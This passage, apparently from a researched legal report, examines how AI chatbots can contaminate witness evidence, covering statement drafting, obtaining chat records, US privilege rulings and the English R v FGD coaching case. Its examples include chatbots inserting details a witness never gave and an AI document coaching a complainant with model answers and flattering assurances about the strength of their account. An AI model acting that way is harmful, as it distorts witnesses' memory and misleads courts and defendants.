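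A line on each page disclosing AI use may not make an officer or juror read more critically. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people, in which a misleading AI-generated article influenced readers whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. A disclaimer had no effect. A warning about AI-generated information made people trust such information less in general but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. These experiments tested people's reasoning about an article rather than their memory of a crime.

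The duty to keep the first draft is more useful to a court. If the draft says that a man "reached for his waistband" and the recording contains no sign of this, a lawyer can ask the officer whether they remember the movement or took it from the draft. Without the draft, the phrase would look like the officer's own observation. *Gibson* suggests also keeping the officer's instructions to the program.

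### A drafting procedure that records who supplied each detail

The following procedure suits a police officer or lawyer drafting a statement for a witness. It takes longer than asking a chatbot for a draft, but it lets someone else trace each fact to the person or program that supplied it.

1. Record the witness's free account before drafting anything. Keep the original recording, even after making a transcript.
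2. Transcribe it, with software if necessary, and check the transcript against the recording. Restore every "maybe" and "I think", and keep the uncorrected transcript.
3. Draft from the transcript in the witness's words. Remove repetition if necessary, but keep doubts and don't put events in a new order unless the witness has made that order clear.
4. Ask open questions about anything unclear or missing. Record the question as well as the answer.
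5. If a chatbot helps with the language, ask it only for a numbered list of suggested corrections. Save the instruction and the full reply, and make each accepted change by hand.
6. Enter every factual detail in a log that shows who first supplied it and where.
7. Ask the witness to read the statement, or read it aloud to them, and invite corrections. Add these to the log with the date.
8. Have the witness sign only when they accept the statement as their own account, with the required declaration of truth.

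Dolan and Hill confirm that police officers and lawyers may write statements for witnesses, and that lawyers may suggest further subjects to cover. The contents must be the witness's own uninfluenced evidence and contain no advocacy. A lawyer can therefore ask a witness to say more about a car, for example, but should not suggest how fast it was going.

For the road accident, the log might look like this. Again, the entries are constructed.

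| Detail | First supplied by | Where | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up, then a bang | Witness | Recording, 2 min 14 s | Keep in this order |
| "Maybe forty, I think" | Witness | Recording, 2 min 17 s | Keep the exact words |
| Miles per hour | Witness, when asked "Forty what?" | Recording, 9 min 40 s | Add, and keep the question |
| The van hit a cyclist | Chatbot | Unrequested change in its list of corrections | Leave out |

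For the last entry, if the witness hasn't seen the chatbot's version, the drafter can ask what else they remember about the bang. The drafter should not ask, "Did the van hit a cyclist?", because that would suggest a cyclist to the witness. If the witness has already read the chatbot's version, the drafter should record that in the log with the date, because any later mention of a cyclist may have come from it.

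A witness writing alone can follow a shorter version by recording themselves on a phone, writing the statement from the recording, and leaving the grammar as it is. If they have already used a chatbot, they should keep the conversation and every draft. Replacing these with a clean document would not remove the chatbot's details from the witness's memory, and it would destroy the best evidence of where those details came from.

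## Obtaining the conversation and comparing accounts

A saved chatbot conversation may be the only record of where a detail in a witness's account came from. Police officers and lawyers need a complete copy of the conversation so they can compare it with what the witness said before and after it. They should get the copy without making the witness reread the chatbot's suggestions, and without collecting more of the witness's private information than the case requires.

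### Questions for the witness

If a witness mentions a chatbot after giving their account, the interviewer can ask:

- Which chatbot did you use, on which account and device, and does anyone else use that account?
- When did you first use it for this, and when did you last use it?
- What did you ask it to do?
- Did you give it anything, such as your police statement, a photograph or someone else's account?
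- Did you type to it or talk to it?
- Did you edit, delete or restart any part of the conversation?
- Did you copy anything from it, practise answers with it or show it to anyone?

These questions don't include any details of the event. The one about someone else's account matters because a witness may have pasted in a message from a friend who was also there, and the chatbot may have mixed the two accounts.

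A witness's answers can help an investigator find the records but can't replace them. In an experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, people usually claimed a chatbot's idea as their own once they had put it into words themselves. A witness who says "it only fixed my spelling" may therefore believe this sincerely but be mistaken.

### Records to keep

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Every prompt and reply, in order | Shows who first mentioned each detail |
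| Dates and times | Shows whether the conversation came before or after each account |
| Edited prompts and replaced replies | The witness may have read a suggestion that is no longer on the screen |
| Deleted and temporary chats | The missing conversation may be the one that matters |
| Saved memory and custom instructions | Can bring in details or requests from outside the conversation |
| Name of the model and its settings | Identifies the program and whether it could search the web |
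| Uploaded files and copied drafts | Shows what the chatbot worked from and where its text went |

Screenshots are a poor substitute for a full export. Some chatbots let users rewrite an earlier prompt, and then show only the conversation that follows from the new version. An export may contain both versions. It may also give times in Coordinated Universal Time, which is an hour behind British clocks in summer, so a conversation at half past midnight can appear under the previous day's date.

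Investigators should ask about deleted chats early, because OpenAI's general policy has been to remove them from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons. Copies may also survive on another device or in an email.

Some chatbots save facts from one conversation and use them in later ones, and these saved memories are easy to overlook. If a witness told a chatbot in March that a friend had seen a knife, and a reply in May mentions the knife, someone who read only the May conversation would think the chatbot invented it. The saved memory may also remain after the witness deletes the March conversation.

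Running the witness's prompts again is no substitute for the original replies, because a new reply shows only what the program might have written, not what the witness read. Companies often replace their models, and even the same model can answer the same prompt differently.

The witness can log in and start the export without opening the conversation. Someone else should then check the file, keep the original unaltered and work from a copy. The witness should not send the chatbot any more messages about the case, since those could change its saved memory.

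A complete record can also help an honest witness by showing that they asked the chatbot only about court procedure. QLS Proctor cites a 2026 English civil case, *Godwin v Godwin*, in which the judge discounted a litigant's evidence because he was not convinced it was free of AI influence.

### What prompts reveal

Prompts can show what an author wanted from a chatbot, as the officer's instructions to Copilot did in *Gibson*. Prompts also caused trouble for an expert witness in a Texas lawsuit over a 2020 explosion at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston. The explosion killed three people and destroyed about 200 homes. Homeowners sued the manufacturer 3M, alleging among other things that it had not properly serviced the factory's gas detection system.

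Koebler (2026), in *‘Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault’*, reports that Jason Autenrieth, an expert hired by 3M, used ChatGPT to write significant parts of his report. His prompts, which came out in the litigation, asked for a report that would "show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion". The plaintiffs' lawyers claim that ChatGPT produced more than 80% of the report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*. The prompts specified the conclusion in advance, but someone reading only the report could have assumed that Autenrieth reached it by weighing the evidence.

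Autenrieth was giving an expert opinion in his report rather than trying to recall the explosion, so his case is not evidence that chatbots change what witnesses remember. It is still a good reason to ask for an eyewitness's prompts. "Correct my spelling" and "make it clear I got a good look at him" might both lead to the sentence "I saw his face clearly", but a lawyer would have much more to ask about the second request.

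Courts have begun to order experts to disclose their prompts. Twigger (2026), in *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures*, describes a pollution case over a fuel terminal in Connecticut. The environmental group that sued hired the historian Naomi Oreskes as an expert, and her research assistant used GPT-4o to select documents for her to read. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the group to disclose the prompts. Arnold & Porter's *Emerging Framework on AI Prompts Privilege and Discovery* (2026) explains that the judge treated the prompts as part of the expert's method, which the other side is entitled to examine.

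In November a district judge upheld the order and added another reason. The prompts helped determine which documents Oreskes saw, so they were part of the basis for her opinions, and US federal rules require experts to disclose that basis. The group has until 18 December to comply, but nobody kept a complete record of the prompts.

Those rulings depend on rules for experts. An eyewitness has no method to disclose, so a lawyer who wants an eyewitness's chatbot conversation normally has to show that it is relevant to the case. Some courts have wider rules. According to QLS Proctor, the Federal Court of Australia requires disclosure when AI has summarised or analysed material that a witness relies on.

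### Privilege in the United States

Even a relevant conversation may be privileged, meaning that the law allows someone to withhold it. In the US, attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and work-product protection covers material prepared for litigation. Judges agree more about how attorney–client privilege applies to chatbots than about how work-product protection does.

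In *United States v. Heppner*, the federal judge Jed Rakoff (2026) ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected a defendant's conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a company executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was the target of the investigation, Heppner used Claude to work out his defence and later shared the results with his lawyers. Agents seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges when they arrested him and searched his home.

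Rakoff gave three reasons for rejecting attorney–client privilege. First, Claude is not a lawyer. Second, the exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect them, train its models on them and disclose them to others, including government authorities. Third, Heppner had not gone to Claude for legal advice in the relevant sense, although Rakoff thought this point was less clear-cut. If Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent. But they had not, and the documents did not become privileged when he later sent them to his lawyers.

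Rakoff held that work-product protection exists to keep lawyers' thinking private. Heppner had acted on his own, and his lawyers accepted that the documents did not reflect their strategy when he created them.

Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan took a different view of work product in *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026). Sohyon Warner was suing without a lawyer, and the defendants demanded everything about her use of AI tools for the lawsuit. Patti refused because they had filed the request 18 days after the deadline. As alternative grounds, he reasoned that the federal civil rules protect material a party prepares for a lawsuit, even if the party has no lawyer. He wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs "are tools, not persons", and found that Warner had not waived the protection by using ChatGPT, because a waiver requires disclosure to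 an opponent or in a way likely to reach one.

The two decisions conflict less than they appear to. Warner represented herself in a civil case, under a rule that expressly covers material prepared by a party. Heppner was a criminal defendant with lawyers, and Rakoff relied on earlier decisions from his region about protecting lawyers' thinking. But the two judges disagree about whether work-product protection can cover preparation that no lawyer asked for.

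Several later decisions have followed Patti's approach. EDRM's *Important A.I. Work Product and Protective Order Decision* (2026) reports that a Colorado federal court, in *Morgan v. V2X*, protected a self-represented person's use of AI but made him name the tool. The court also barred the parties from uploading confidential material to consumer AI platforms. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that a Texas judge expressly rejected Rakoff's reasoning and held that sharing information with ChatGPT does not necessarily waive work-product protection.

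In New York, the judge in *Assini v Hayward* (2026) blocked subpoenas to an AI company for a self-represented defendant's prompts and uploads and the AI's replies. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs from Discovery* reports that the court agreed with the defendant's comparison of using AI to making notes on a legal pad or discussing strategy with a colleague. The subpoenas also covered AI use in drafting sworn statements, according to National Law Review's *New York Court Recognizes Work-Product Protection for AI Prompts and Outputs* (2026).

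That is a problem when a party is also an eyewitness. An injured driver who sues without a lawyer might ask a chatbot for legal arguments and, in the same conversation, discuss whether the traffic light was red. The arguments are ordinary preparation, but discussing the light may have changed her evidence. A judge could read the conversation privately and disclose only the part about the light. In *Warner*, Patti privately reviewed two investigation reports before deciding that the defendants could withhold them. A court can also order disclosure despite work-product protection when an opponent has a substantial need for the material and cannot reasonably get the equivalent elsewhere. The defendant's lawyer could argue that the conversation is the only record of what the chatbot told the driver.

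None of these US decisions concerned an ordinary eyewitness. Bystanders are not parties to the case, and neither are complainants in criminal prosecutions, so they probably can't claim either protection unless a party's lawyer asked them to use the chatbot.

The company that runs the chatbot may also have a copy of the conversation. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that a US federal judge ordered OpenAI to release ChatGPT records linked to a school shooting in British Columbia, with most redactions removed. Those records were the attacker's, not a witness's. The subpoenas in *Assini* failed, so a lawyer can't count on getting a conversation from the company.

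### Privacy and phone searches in England

Privilege is unlikely to protect most witnesses' chatbot conversations in England either. Legal advice privilege requires a lawyer, and litigation privilege belongs to someone preparing for litigation as a party. A complainant is not a party to the prosecution. The witness's right to privacy places more important limits on obtaining the conversations.

A phone can contain years of messages, photographs and medical information. A chatbot account may be more revealing, because people use chatbots to discuss illness, relationships and trauma. A complainant who expects the defence to read all of this may decide not to report a crime, or may avoid asking anyone for help before the trial.

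The Court of Appeal set out the English approach to phone searches in *R v Bater-James* (2020). Investigators need a proper basis for asking to look at a witness's device, usually a reasonable line of enquiry. They must have reasonable grounds to believe it may contain something relevant to the investigation or the likely issues at trial. The court rejected any presumption that police should inspect or download a complainant's phone in every case.

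Any search must also be proportionate. The court told investigators to consider whether they could get what they needed by looking at particular messages or taking screenshots, without keeping the phone. If they need a download, they should limit it where possible by date, contact or search term. They should tell the witness what they will examine and what they may have to disclose. If a witness refuses access or deletes relevant material, the judge should consider the reasons and whether the trial can still be fair.

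The Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 put similar limits into law. When someone voluntarily hands over a device, police may extract information from it only if they reasonably believe it is relevant to a reasonable line of enquiry and the extraction is necessary and proportionate. They must not put undue pressure on the person, and must explain in writing that refusing will not by itself end the investigation.

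These rules would not justify downloading a complainant's phone simply because many people use AI chatbots. The grounds would be much stronger if the complainant said they had practised answers with a chatbot, or if new details appeared in a statement soon after they had used one. The complainant in *R v FGD* had to produce her phone's contents partway through the trial. Asking about chatbots at the first interview could avoid such a late search.

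A proportionate request might cover every conversation about the event since it happened, with the related uploads and saved-memory entries. A full account export usually contains far more, so the witness or an independent person could select the relevant conversations, and the judge could resolve any dispute about the selection. Screenshots of only the incriminating or helpful replies would be too narrow, because they might omit the prompts that produced them.

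Once the prosecution has obtained a chatbot conversation, it must disclose anything in it that might reasonably be considered capable of weakening its case or helping the defence. A chatbot reply that introduced a disputed detail would usually meet that test, but an unrelated message about the witness's health would not.

### A table for comparing accounts

To compare accounts, a lawyer or investigator can make a table of what the witness said about each disputed detail on each occasion. The table should give the date and the witness's exact words, including any doubts. It should also include evidence that could not have come from the witness or the chatbot, such as security-camera footage.

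The investigator should ideally fill in the first account before reading the conversation, since the chatbot's version could influence them too. The investigator should distinguish between a detail the witness denied, one they did not mention and one nobody asked about. If the witness gave no account before using the chatbot, their opening prompt may be the earliest record of what they remembered.

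In a hypothetical case, a witness saw a fight outside a pub on 2 March and gave the police a recorded account the next day. In May the witness used a chatbot to prepare a fuller statement.

| Detail | First account, 3 March | Chat, 9 May | Statement, 20 May | Testimony, 14 October | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who struck first | "The tall one hit him first" | Witness types the same | Same | Same | None |
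| Object | "Something in his hand" | Chatbot asks, "Was the bottle full or empty?" | "A bottle" | "A bottle, definitely" | Broken bottle with the victim's blood on it |
| Clothing | "A dark top" | Chatbot's draft has "a navy hoodie" | "A navy hoodie" | "A navy hoodie" | Camera shows a black jacket with no hood |
| Name shouted | Not mentioned or asked about | Witness, after an open question: "Someone shouted 'Danny'" | "Someone shouted 'Danny'" | Same | Name audible on an emergency call |
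| Distance | "Ten metres, but I'm bad at distances" | Chatbot's draft has "ten metres away" | "Ten metres away" | "Ten metres, I'm sure" | 23 metres when measured |

Two months earlier, the witness's account already included the claim that the tall man struck first, so the chatbot did not introduce it. The witness could still be wrong, and no other evidence settles who struck first.

The bottle is harder to assess. The chatbot presupposed it, but the physical evidence shows that someone probably did use one. The court should still not treat the witness's "definitely" as separate confirmation, and blood on the bottle does not prove that the tall man was holding it.

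The navy hoodie is the clearest sign of contamination. It first appears in the chatbot's draft, the witness then repeats it, and the camera footage contradicts it. The witness might have made the same mistake without the chatbot, but the sequence gives a lawyer a specific reason to doubt this detail without dismissing the entire account.

By contrast, the shouted name is new but came from the witness, and the emergency call supports it. In later interviews, people often correctly remember details they left out of earlier ones. The investigator should still ask whether the witness heard the name from anyone else between March and May.

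The distance the witness gave never changed, but the chatbot's draft left out their doubt about it, and by October they were sure. The measurement shows why the statement should have included that doubt.

Sometimes an early account exists but the other side can't get it. In *Warner*, Patti refused to order the release of reports based on a company lawyer's witness interviews, after confirming that no witness had given a written, recorded or verbatim statement. Warner had the witnesses' names and could have questioned them under oath. But their answers would have been later accounts, so a recording is much more useful for this comparison than a lawyer's private notes.

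### How suggestion weakens a report

When a chatbot has suggested a detail to a witness, the witness's later report of it is usually weaker evidence that the detail is true. A likelihood ratio can measure how much weaker. It is the probability that the witness would report the detail if it were true, divided by the probability that they would report it if it were false. A ratio of 1 means the report is not evidence either way.

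Suppose witnesses report a true detail 80% of the time. That figure is assumed, but the rates for reporting a false detail come from the first test in Chan and colleagues' robbery experiment, where they were 10.8% in the control group and 36.4% in the group misled by the generative chatbot.

- Without suggestion: 80 ÷ 10.8 = 7.4
- After suggestion: 80 ÷ 36.4 = 2.2

The ratio is then multiplied by the prior odds, meaning the odds that the detail was true before considering the witness's report. If the prior odds were even, they become 7.4 to 1 without suggestion, a probability of 88% (7.4 ÷ 8.4), and 2.2 to 1 after it, a probability of 69% (2.2 ÷ 3.2). A report made after suggestion still makes the detail more likely to be true, but by much less.

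The result depends on the assumptions, as the next table shows. Each row changes one assumption from the original calculation.

| Assumption | Without suggestion | After suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 88% | 69% |
| False-report rates after a week (20.4% and 36.8%) | 80% | 68% |
| True details reported 60% of the time | 85% | 62% |
| Prior probability of one in five | 65% | 35% |

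The calculation also assumes that suggestion doesn't affect reports of true details, but Loftus's stop sign experiment indicates that it does. If suggestion raised the reporting of true details from 80% to 95%, the probability after suggestion would be 72% rather than 69%.

If the witness reported the detail before using the chatbot, the chatbot could not have influenced that report, so the report keeps its original weight. Repeating the detail in court afterwards adds little to it.

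Independent evidence can restore much of the confidence in a detail that was lost because of suggestion. Suppose a camera image is nine times as likely if the detail is true as if it is false. Multiplying the odds of 2.2 to 1 by 9 gives about 20 to 1, or a probability of 95%. This works only if the evidence is independent, so another witness who had read the same chatbot draft would add much less.

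These figures illustrate the logic and do not apply to any real witness, because nobody knows the correct rates for a particular person, event and conversation. In *R v Adams* (1996), the English Court of Appeal disapproved of inviting jurors to use this kind of formula to weigh ordinary evidence.

### Why no sign identifies a false memory

Without earlier accounts or independent evidence, a court may look for signs of contamination in the testimony itself. In a 2009 review, Daniel Bernstein and Elizabeth Loftus found that true memories can differ from false ones on average, but that nobody can reliably tell whether a single memory is true without independent corroboration.

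John Wixted and Gary Wells argued in 2017 that a witness's confidence at a first, properly conducted lineup is a good guide to accuracy. Confidence at trial is much less reliable. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett examined 161 trial transcripts with eyewitness evidence from the cases of people whom DNA evidence later cleared. In 57% of them, witnesses admitted that they had been unsure when they first made the identification. A rise in confidence is a reason to look for confirming feedback, but in Greenspan's research confidence also grew without any.

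Vividness is also a weak guide to whether a memory is real. In 1986 Jonathan Schooler, Delia Gerhard and Elizabeth Loftus compared descriptions of a road sign from people who had seen it and people to whom it had only been suggested. On average, descriptions of the suggested sign contained fewer sensory details and more expressions of doubt. But readers could barely tell the two kinds apart, and improved only somewhat when told what to look for. In a later study, Julia Shaw showed people videos of others describing real and implanted memories, and the viewers identified the false ones no better than chance. Vividness is even less useful if a chatbot has added sensory details to an account or removed doubts from it.

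Jurors may also trust a witness who tells the same story every time. Ronald Fisher, Neil Brewer and Gregory Mitchell reviewed the research in 2009 and found that inconsistency in part of an account is a poor guide to the accuracy of the rest. A contradicted detail is suspect because both versions can't be right, but the other details may still be accurate. A consistent account can also be wrong, since a witness who has rehearsed from a chatbot's draft can repeat a false detail perfectly.

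Criteria-based content analysis is a more formal method in which a trained assessor scores a statement for up to 19 features, such as quoted conversation, spontaneous corrections and admissions of not remembering. In theory, people describing a real experience include more of these features than people inventing one. Aldert Vrij's 2005 review of 37 studies put the error rate in laboratory research at about 30%.

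That error rate mostly concerns telling truth from lies. Someone with a false memory is not inventing a story, so the theory gives less reason to expect a low score. The method also assesses a whole statement, while contamination may affect only one detail, such as the colour of a jacket. A chatbot could raise the score by adding quoted speech or lower it by deleting a spontaneous correction.

Even if the method worked equally well on single false memories, a 30% error rate would cause serious mistakes. If 10 out of 100 details were false, the method would flag 7 of them, but it would also flag 27 of the 90 true ones. About four in five of the flagged details would therefore be true.

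AI-text detectors estimate whether a program wrote a text. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven of them on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-generated. Some newer detectors are much more accurate, but short statements and text that a person has heavily edited remain harder to classify.

Even a perfect detector of chatbot-written text would identify only who wrote the words, not where the facts came from. It would flag an accurate account that a witness dictated and a chatbot rewrote, but miss a false detail that the witness took from a chatbot's reply and reworded.

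## Remedies in English courts

An English judge who learns that a witness has practised their evidence with a chatbot can respond in ways ranging from telling the jury to ending the prosecution. The trial judge in *R v FGD* ended the prosecution, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision on 4 June 2026, holding that a jury could have judged the evidence fairly if it knew about the coaching. The ruling is persuasive on its facts, but the court relied on an early recording of the complainant's account and a surviving record of what the AI wrote, and many witnesses will have neither.

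### The documents on the complainant's phone

The case was a rape trial at Lewes Crown Court. The complainant and the defendant had previously had casual, consensual sex, which the complainant had ended some weeks before. On the night of the alleged rape, the complainant was under the influence of alcohol and drugs. The prosecution said that the complainant would not have consented and was obviously in no condition to do so. The defence said that there had been no penetration or, if there had, that the complainant had consented.

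The complainant was the only prosecution witness. In cross-examination, the defence challenged them about where they had been at a particular time that evening. The complainant went home, searched their cloud storage and came back with screenshots showing their movements. When the prosecution asked to recall them so that the jury could see the screenshots, the defence asked for a full download of the complainant's phone. The trial judge, Recorder Hay, ordered the download and adjourned the trial for some days.

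The download contained two documents, which summarised what the complainant remembered of the night, then set out 24 questions a defence lawyer might ask, with suggested answers, under headings such as "On Consent and Capacity". The Court of Appeal called the questions "highly pertinent". The introduction also gave confirming feedback by promising to show the complainant "how strong and consistent your account actually is".

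The complainant explained that they had "put stuff into AI" to prepare for court. The defence did not accept that AI had written the documents and thought they might have come from a real person. For the purposes of the appeal, the Court of Appeal assumed that AI had written them in response to the complainant's prompts, but it did not know what those prompts said. The complainant may have asked for model answers, or may have received them after asking a general question about cross-examination.

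The defence applied for a stay of proceedings, a court order halting the case. It argued that cross-examination could not separate the complainant's own evidence from someone else's. Prosecution counsel replied in writing that the trial could deal with any difficulty. But at the hearing, after the recorder decided that the documents were evidence of coaching, counsel appeared to concede that the case could not go on. The recorder said he could not see what remedy was available and ordered the stay.

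### The rule against coaching

The recorder relied on the Court of Appeal's *R v Momodou (Henry); R v Limani (Beher)* (2005), the leading English authority on coaching. The case arose from a night of violence in February 2002 at the Yarl's Wood immigration detention centre, where fire destroyed half the building. The prosecution relied heavily on detention officers from the security company Group 4. Before the trial, some of them attended training that Group 4's solicitors had arranged.

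The court held that nobody may train or coach prosecution or defence witnesses for a criminal trial. It based this on an older principle that witnesses should not discuss their evidence with each other or read each other's statements. Each witness should give their own evidence, influenced as little as possible by what anyone else has said.

Training threatens this even when the trainer knows nothing about the facts. A witness may sense, perhaps unconsciously, that part of their account is "not quite what is required". An honest witness may then change the emphasis to fit a version that seems more accurate or better remembered, while a dishonest one will quickly work out how to improve their story. The danger is greater when witnesses train together, because their accounts may grow more alike. The court accepted that these effects were not inevitable but thought the risk was always present.

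Most of this reasoning applies to chatbots. A witness who reads 24 suggested answers learns what a persuasive answer sounds like, even if the program adds no new facts. A witness who uses a chatbot alone is less likely to match their account to another witness's, unless they paste in the other witness's statement. 2 Hare Court (2025), a barristers' chambers, explains that permitted witness training must come from a reputable body with no knowledge of the case. A chatbot that has received the witness's account can't meet that condition.

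Breaking the rule does not automatically end a trial. In *Momodou*, both sides agreed that the officers' training had been "wholly inappropriate and improper". The trial judge harshly criticised it, told the jury that witness training was unlawful, and let the case continue. The jury convicted Henry Momodou and Beher Limani of violent disorder, and the Court of Appeal dismissed their appeals. The court said the trial process can almost always deal with difficulties facing the defence, and that juries "lean over backwards" to avoid unfairness to a defendant.

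But the *Momodou* judge did withdraw the case against another defendant, because the evidence came largely from trained witnesses. In some ways that case is closer to *FGD* than the cases against Momodou and Limani are. Several officers who knew Momodou described seeing him at the scene, and a security camera had filmed Limani, whereas the prosecution of FGD depended on one person. In *FGD*, the Court of Appeal mentioned the withdrawn case but had no further details of it, so it is unclear whether those witnesses had also given accounts before their training.

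### Why the Court of Appeal reversed the stay

A stay is an exceptional measure of last resort, and the Court of Appeal could not tell which alternatives the recorder had considered. It understood why he had made the mistake, given the prosecution's apparent concession. It said that in future, lawyers on both sides should raise every way the trial could deal with the problem, so that the judge can rule on each.

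The court's first main reason was that the complainant's recorded police interview, which served as their evidence-in-chief, took place long before they used AI. They had given it shortly after first complaining to the police, some years before the trial. They had also texted friends at the time. The court said that if this information was right, all the evidence-in-chief was uncontaminated, and the jury would only need to compare the answers in cross-examination with the AI documents.

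The court also relied on the documents. Coaching usually happens in private, so nobody can discover exactly what the trainer suggested. In this case, the court said, everything the AI "coach" had provided was on record, and the jury could read it in full or hear an agreed summary.

Both reasons have limits. The interview shows what the complainant said before using AI, but the defence tests that interview through cross-examination. If the complainant had learned good answers to the most likely questions, cross-examination might not have tested the interview properly.

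The record was also less complete than the court's description suggests, because it did not include the prompts. The introduction to the documents said that the AI wanted to "check in with you again" and referred to everything the complainant had shared about the night, which suggests there were earlier exchanges. Without them, a jury could read a suggested answer but might not know whether a fact in it came from the complainant or the program.

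These gaps made a fair trial harder, but the recorder had to decide whether they made it impossible. He could first have adjourned to allow a search for the missing prompts.

Some reports of the case misattribute statements. Canadian Lawyer's *UK trial halts over witness’ AI use* says the recorder called the evidence-in-chief "uncontaminated". The Court of Appeal said that, as a reason for overruling him. Eastern Eye's *How a UK rape trial sparked a warning over AI-generated testimony* reports that judges warned of AI reshaping an honest witness's memory or helping a dishonest one. That passage comes from *Momodou* and is about people training witnesses.

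Peters & Peters' *Don't prompt the witness* (2026) says the Court of Appeal agreed that the documents amounted to coaching. The court did treat them as coaching, but the prosecution had not argued otherwise, so the court did not have to decide when a chatbot's help with court procedure becomes coaching. A later case may depend on that question.

### From agreed facts to a stay

On appeal, the prosecution listed steps that the recorder could have taken instead of ordering a stay. A judge might use several of them in the same trial.

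The mildest remedy is to give the jury a short statement, agreed by both sides, of when the witness used the chatbot and what it suggested. Jurors then know how the witness prepared when they judge the testimony. This takes little effort and spares the witness further questions, but it fails if the two sides disagree about something important. In *FGD* they could have agreed on what the documents contained, but not on who wrote them.

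Recalling the witness lets the defence explore such disputes. With copies of the documents in front of the jury, a lawyer can go through the suggested answers one at a time and ask whether the witness said the same thing in the recorded interview. If the replies leave the prosecution's case too weak, the defence can make a submission of no case to answer, which asks the judge to stop the trial. Recalling a witness works best when they know where each answer came from. A witness with source confusion may sincerely insist that a suggested detail is a memory, and a second cross-examination could then make them more convincing.

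The judge can direct jurors on how to use what they have learned about the chatbot. This can stop them from treating a fluent, confident answer as a sign of accuracy, or from assuming that a coached witness must be lying, though a vague direction may achieve very little.

The judge can adjourn if the defence needs more time to look for missing prompts or earlier accounts. If the jury has already heard too much without knowing about the coaching, the judge can discharge it and start again with a new jury, which can learn about the chatbot from the beginning. But neither step restores the witness's original memory, which may fade further during the delay. By a second trial, the witness has also had a full rehearsal in answering a barrister's questions.

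Excluding the evidence prevents jurors from relying on testimony they cannot assess. It is most useful when other evidence remains, such as camera footage of a robbery that a bystander also described. When the prosecution has only one witness, exclusion ends the case as a stay would, as the defence pointed out in *FGD*. Partial exclusion would not have solved the problem there, because the suspect evidence was the complainant's answers to the defence's questions, and removing those would have left the jury with an untested interview.

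A stay goes further by stopping the prosecution. A judge can order one if a fair trial is impossible or if official misconduct is so serious that a trial would be an affront to justice. In *Maxwell*, according to Crimeline's summary, police falsified a witness's custody records and colluded in his perjury. The Court of Appeal said that the trial judge might well have stayed the prosecution or excluded the witness's evidence.

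A stay can be justified even if the police and prosecution are blameless, because someone else's actions can make a trial unfair. For example, according to the London criminal solicitors' association LCCSA in its summary of a 2001 decision, a judge can stop a trial if interference has led witnesses to testify against a defendant when they would otherwise have testified in the defendant's favour.

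Courts have good reason to try the other remedies before a stay. A stay protects the defendant from an unfair conviction, but nobody then decides whether the allegation was true. The complainant in *FGD* would have lost any chance of a verdict because of how they prepared for one part of the trial.

### Witnesses without an early recording or a saved conversation

The Court of Appeal's two reasons are easier to evaluate by considering cases where one or both do not apply. The table compares four versions of a case with a single important witness. Only the first resembles *FGD*, and the suggested responses to the other three are inferences from that decision.

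| Early recording | Chatbot conversation | What the jury can compare | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exists | Saved | Testimony with both the early account and the chatbot's suggestions | Agreed facts, recall and a direction |
| None | Saved | Testimony with the witness's prompts and the chatbot's replies | The same if the witness described the event before the chatbot did; otherwise consider exclusion |
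| Exists | Deleted | Testimony with the early account only | A direction to be cautious about anything new |
| None | Deleted | Testimony with other evidence, if there is any | Exclusion, or a stay if nothing else can make the trial fair |

A bystander who sees a stabbing might give the police only a name and phone number, then write their first statement with a chatbot two months later. Their evidence-in-chief would then come after the chatbot conversation, so the Court of Appeal's main reason for allowing the trial to continue would not apply.

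The saved conversation may partly replace the missing interview. If the bystander began by describing the stabbing in their own words, that message is a kind of early account, and jurors can see what the chatbot added later. But if the first message was "write me a witness statement about a stabbing outside a pub", nothing in the conversation shows what the bystander remembered before reading the draft. An emergency call or a text sent that night would then be very important.

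Now suppose that the bystander gave a full recorded interview the next morning, practised with a chatbot a year later and deleted the conversation. Nothing in the interview could have come from the chatbot. But if the bystander first mentions in court that the attacker had a limp, nobody can check whether that detail came from the chatbot. The judge can explain this to the jury, including what the defence has lost because of the deletion, and the defence can ask the bystander why they deleted the conversation.

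An early recording is therefore more useful than a saved conversation, but it helps only with the subjects it covers. The defence in *FGD* challenged the complainant about where they had been at a particular time. If a police interviewer never asked about that, the recording can't show whether an answer at trial has changed.

A case with neither record and no other evidence is the hardest. The argument that persuaded the recorder would be much stronger in such a case. Dechert notes that the facts in *FGD* allowed the court to cure the prejudice but warns that this "will not always be the case".

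### Whether jurors can judge the influence

The defence argued that even the strongest jury direction could not make the trial fair, because the suggested answers concerned the central part of the complainant's evidence and jurors could not tell how far those answers had shaped the testimony.

Research supports part of this argument, since nobody can reliably tell from testimony alone whether a particular memory is false. But jurors do not need to measure the influence exactly. The prosecution must make them sure of guilt, so if the case depends on an answer that may not be the complainant's own, they should acquit. The difficulty is recognising that a sincere, confident witness could be repeating a suggestion.

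Many people underestimate this risk. *Evaluating witness testimony* (Helm, 2021) cites a 2006 study in which 94% of memory experts, but only 60% of laypeople, agreed that testimony often reflects information a witness obtained after the event. In a later analysis of 23 surveys covering 4,669 people, the lay figure was 72%. In an American telephone survey of 1,838 people, 63% agreed that memory works like a video camera, and almost 48% thought that a memory does not change once formed. None of the 73 experts in that survey agreed with either statement.

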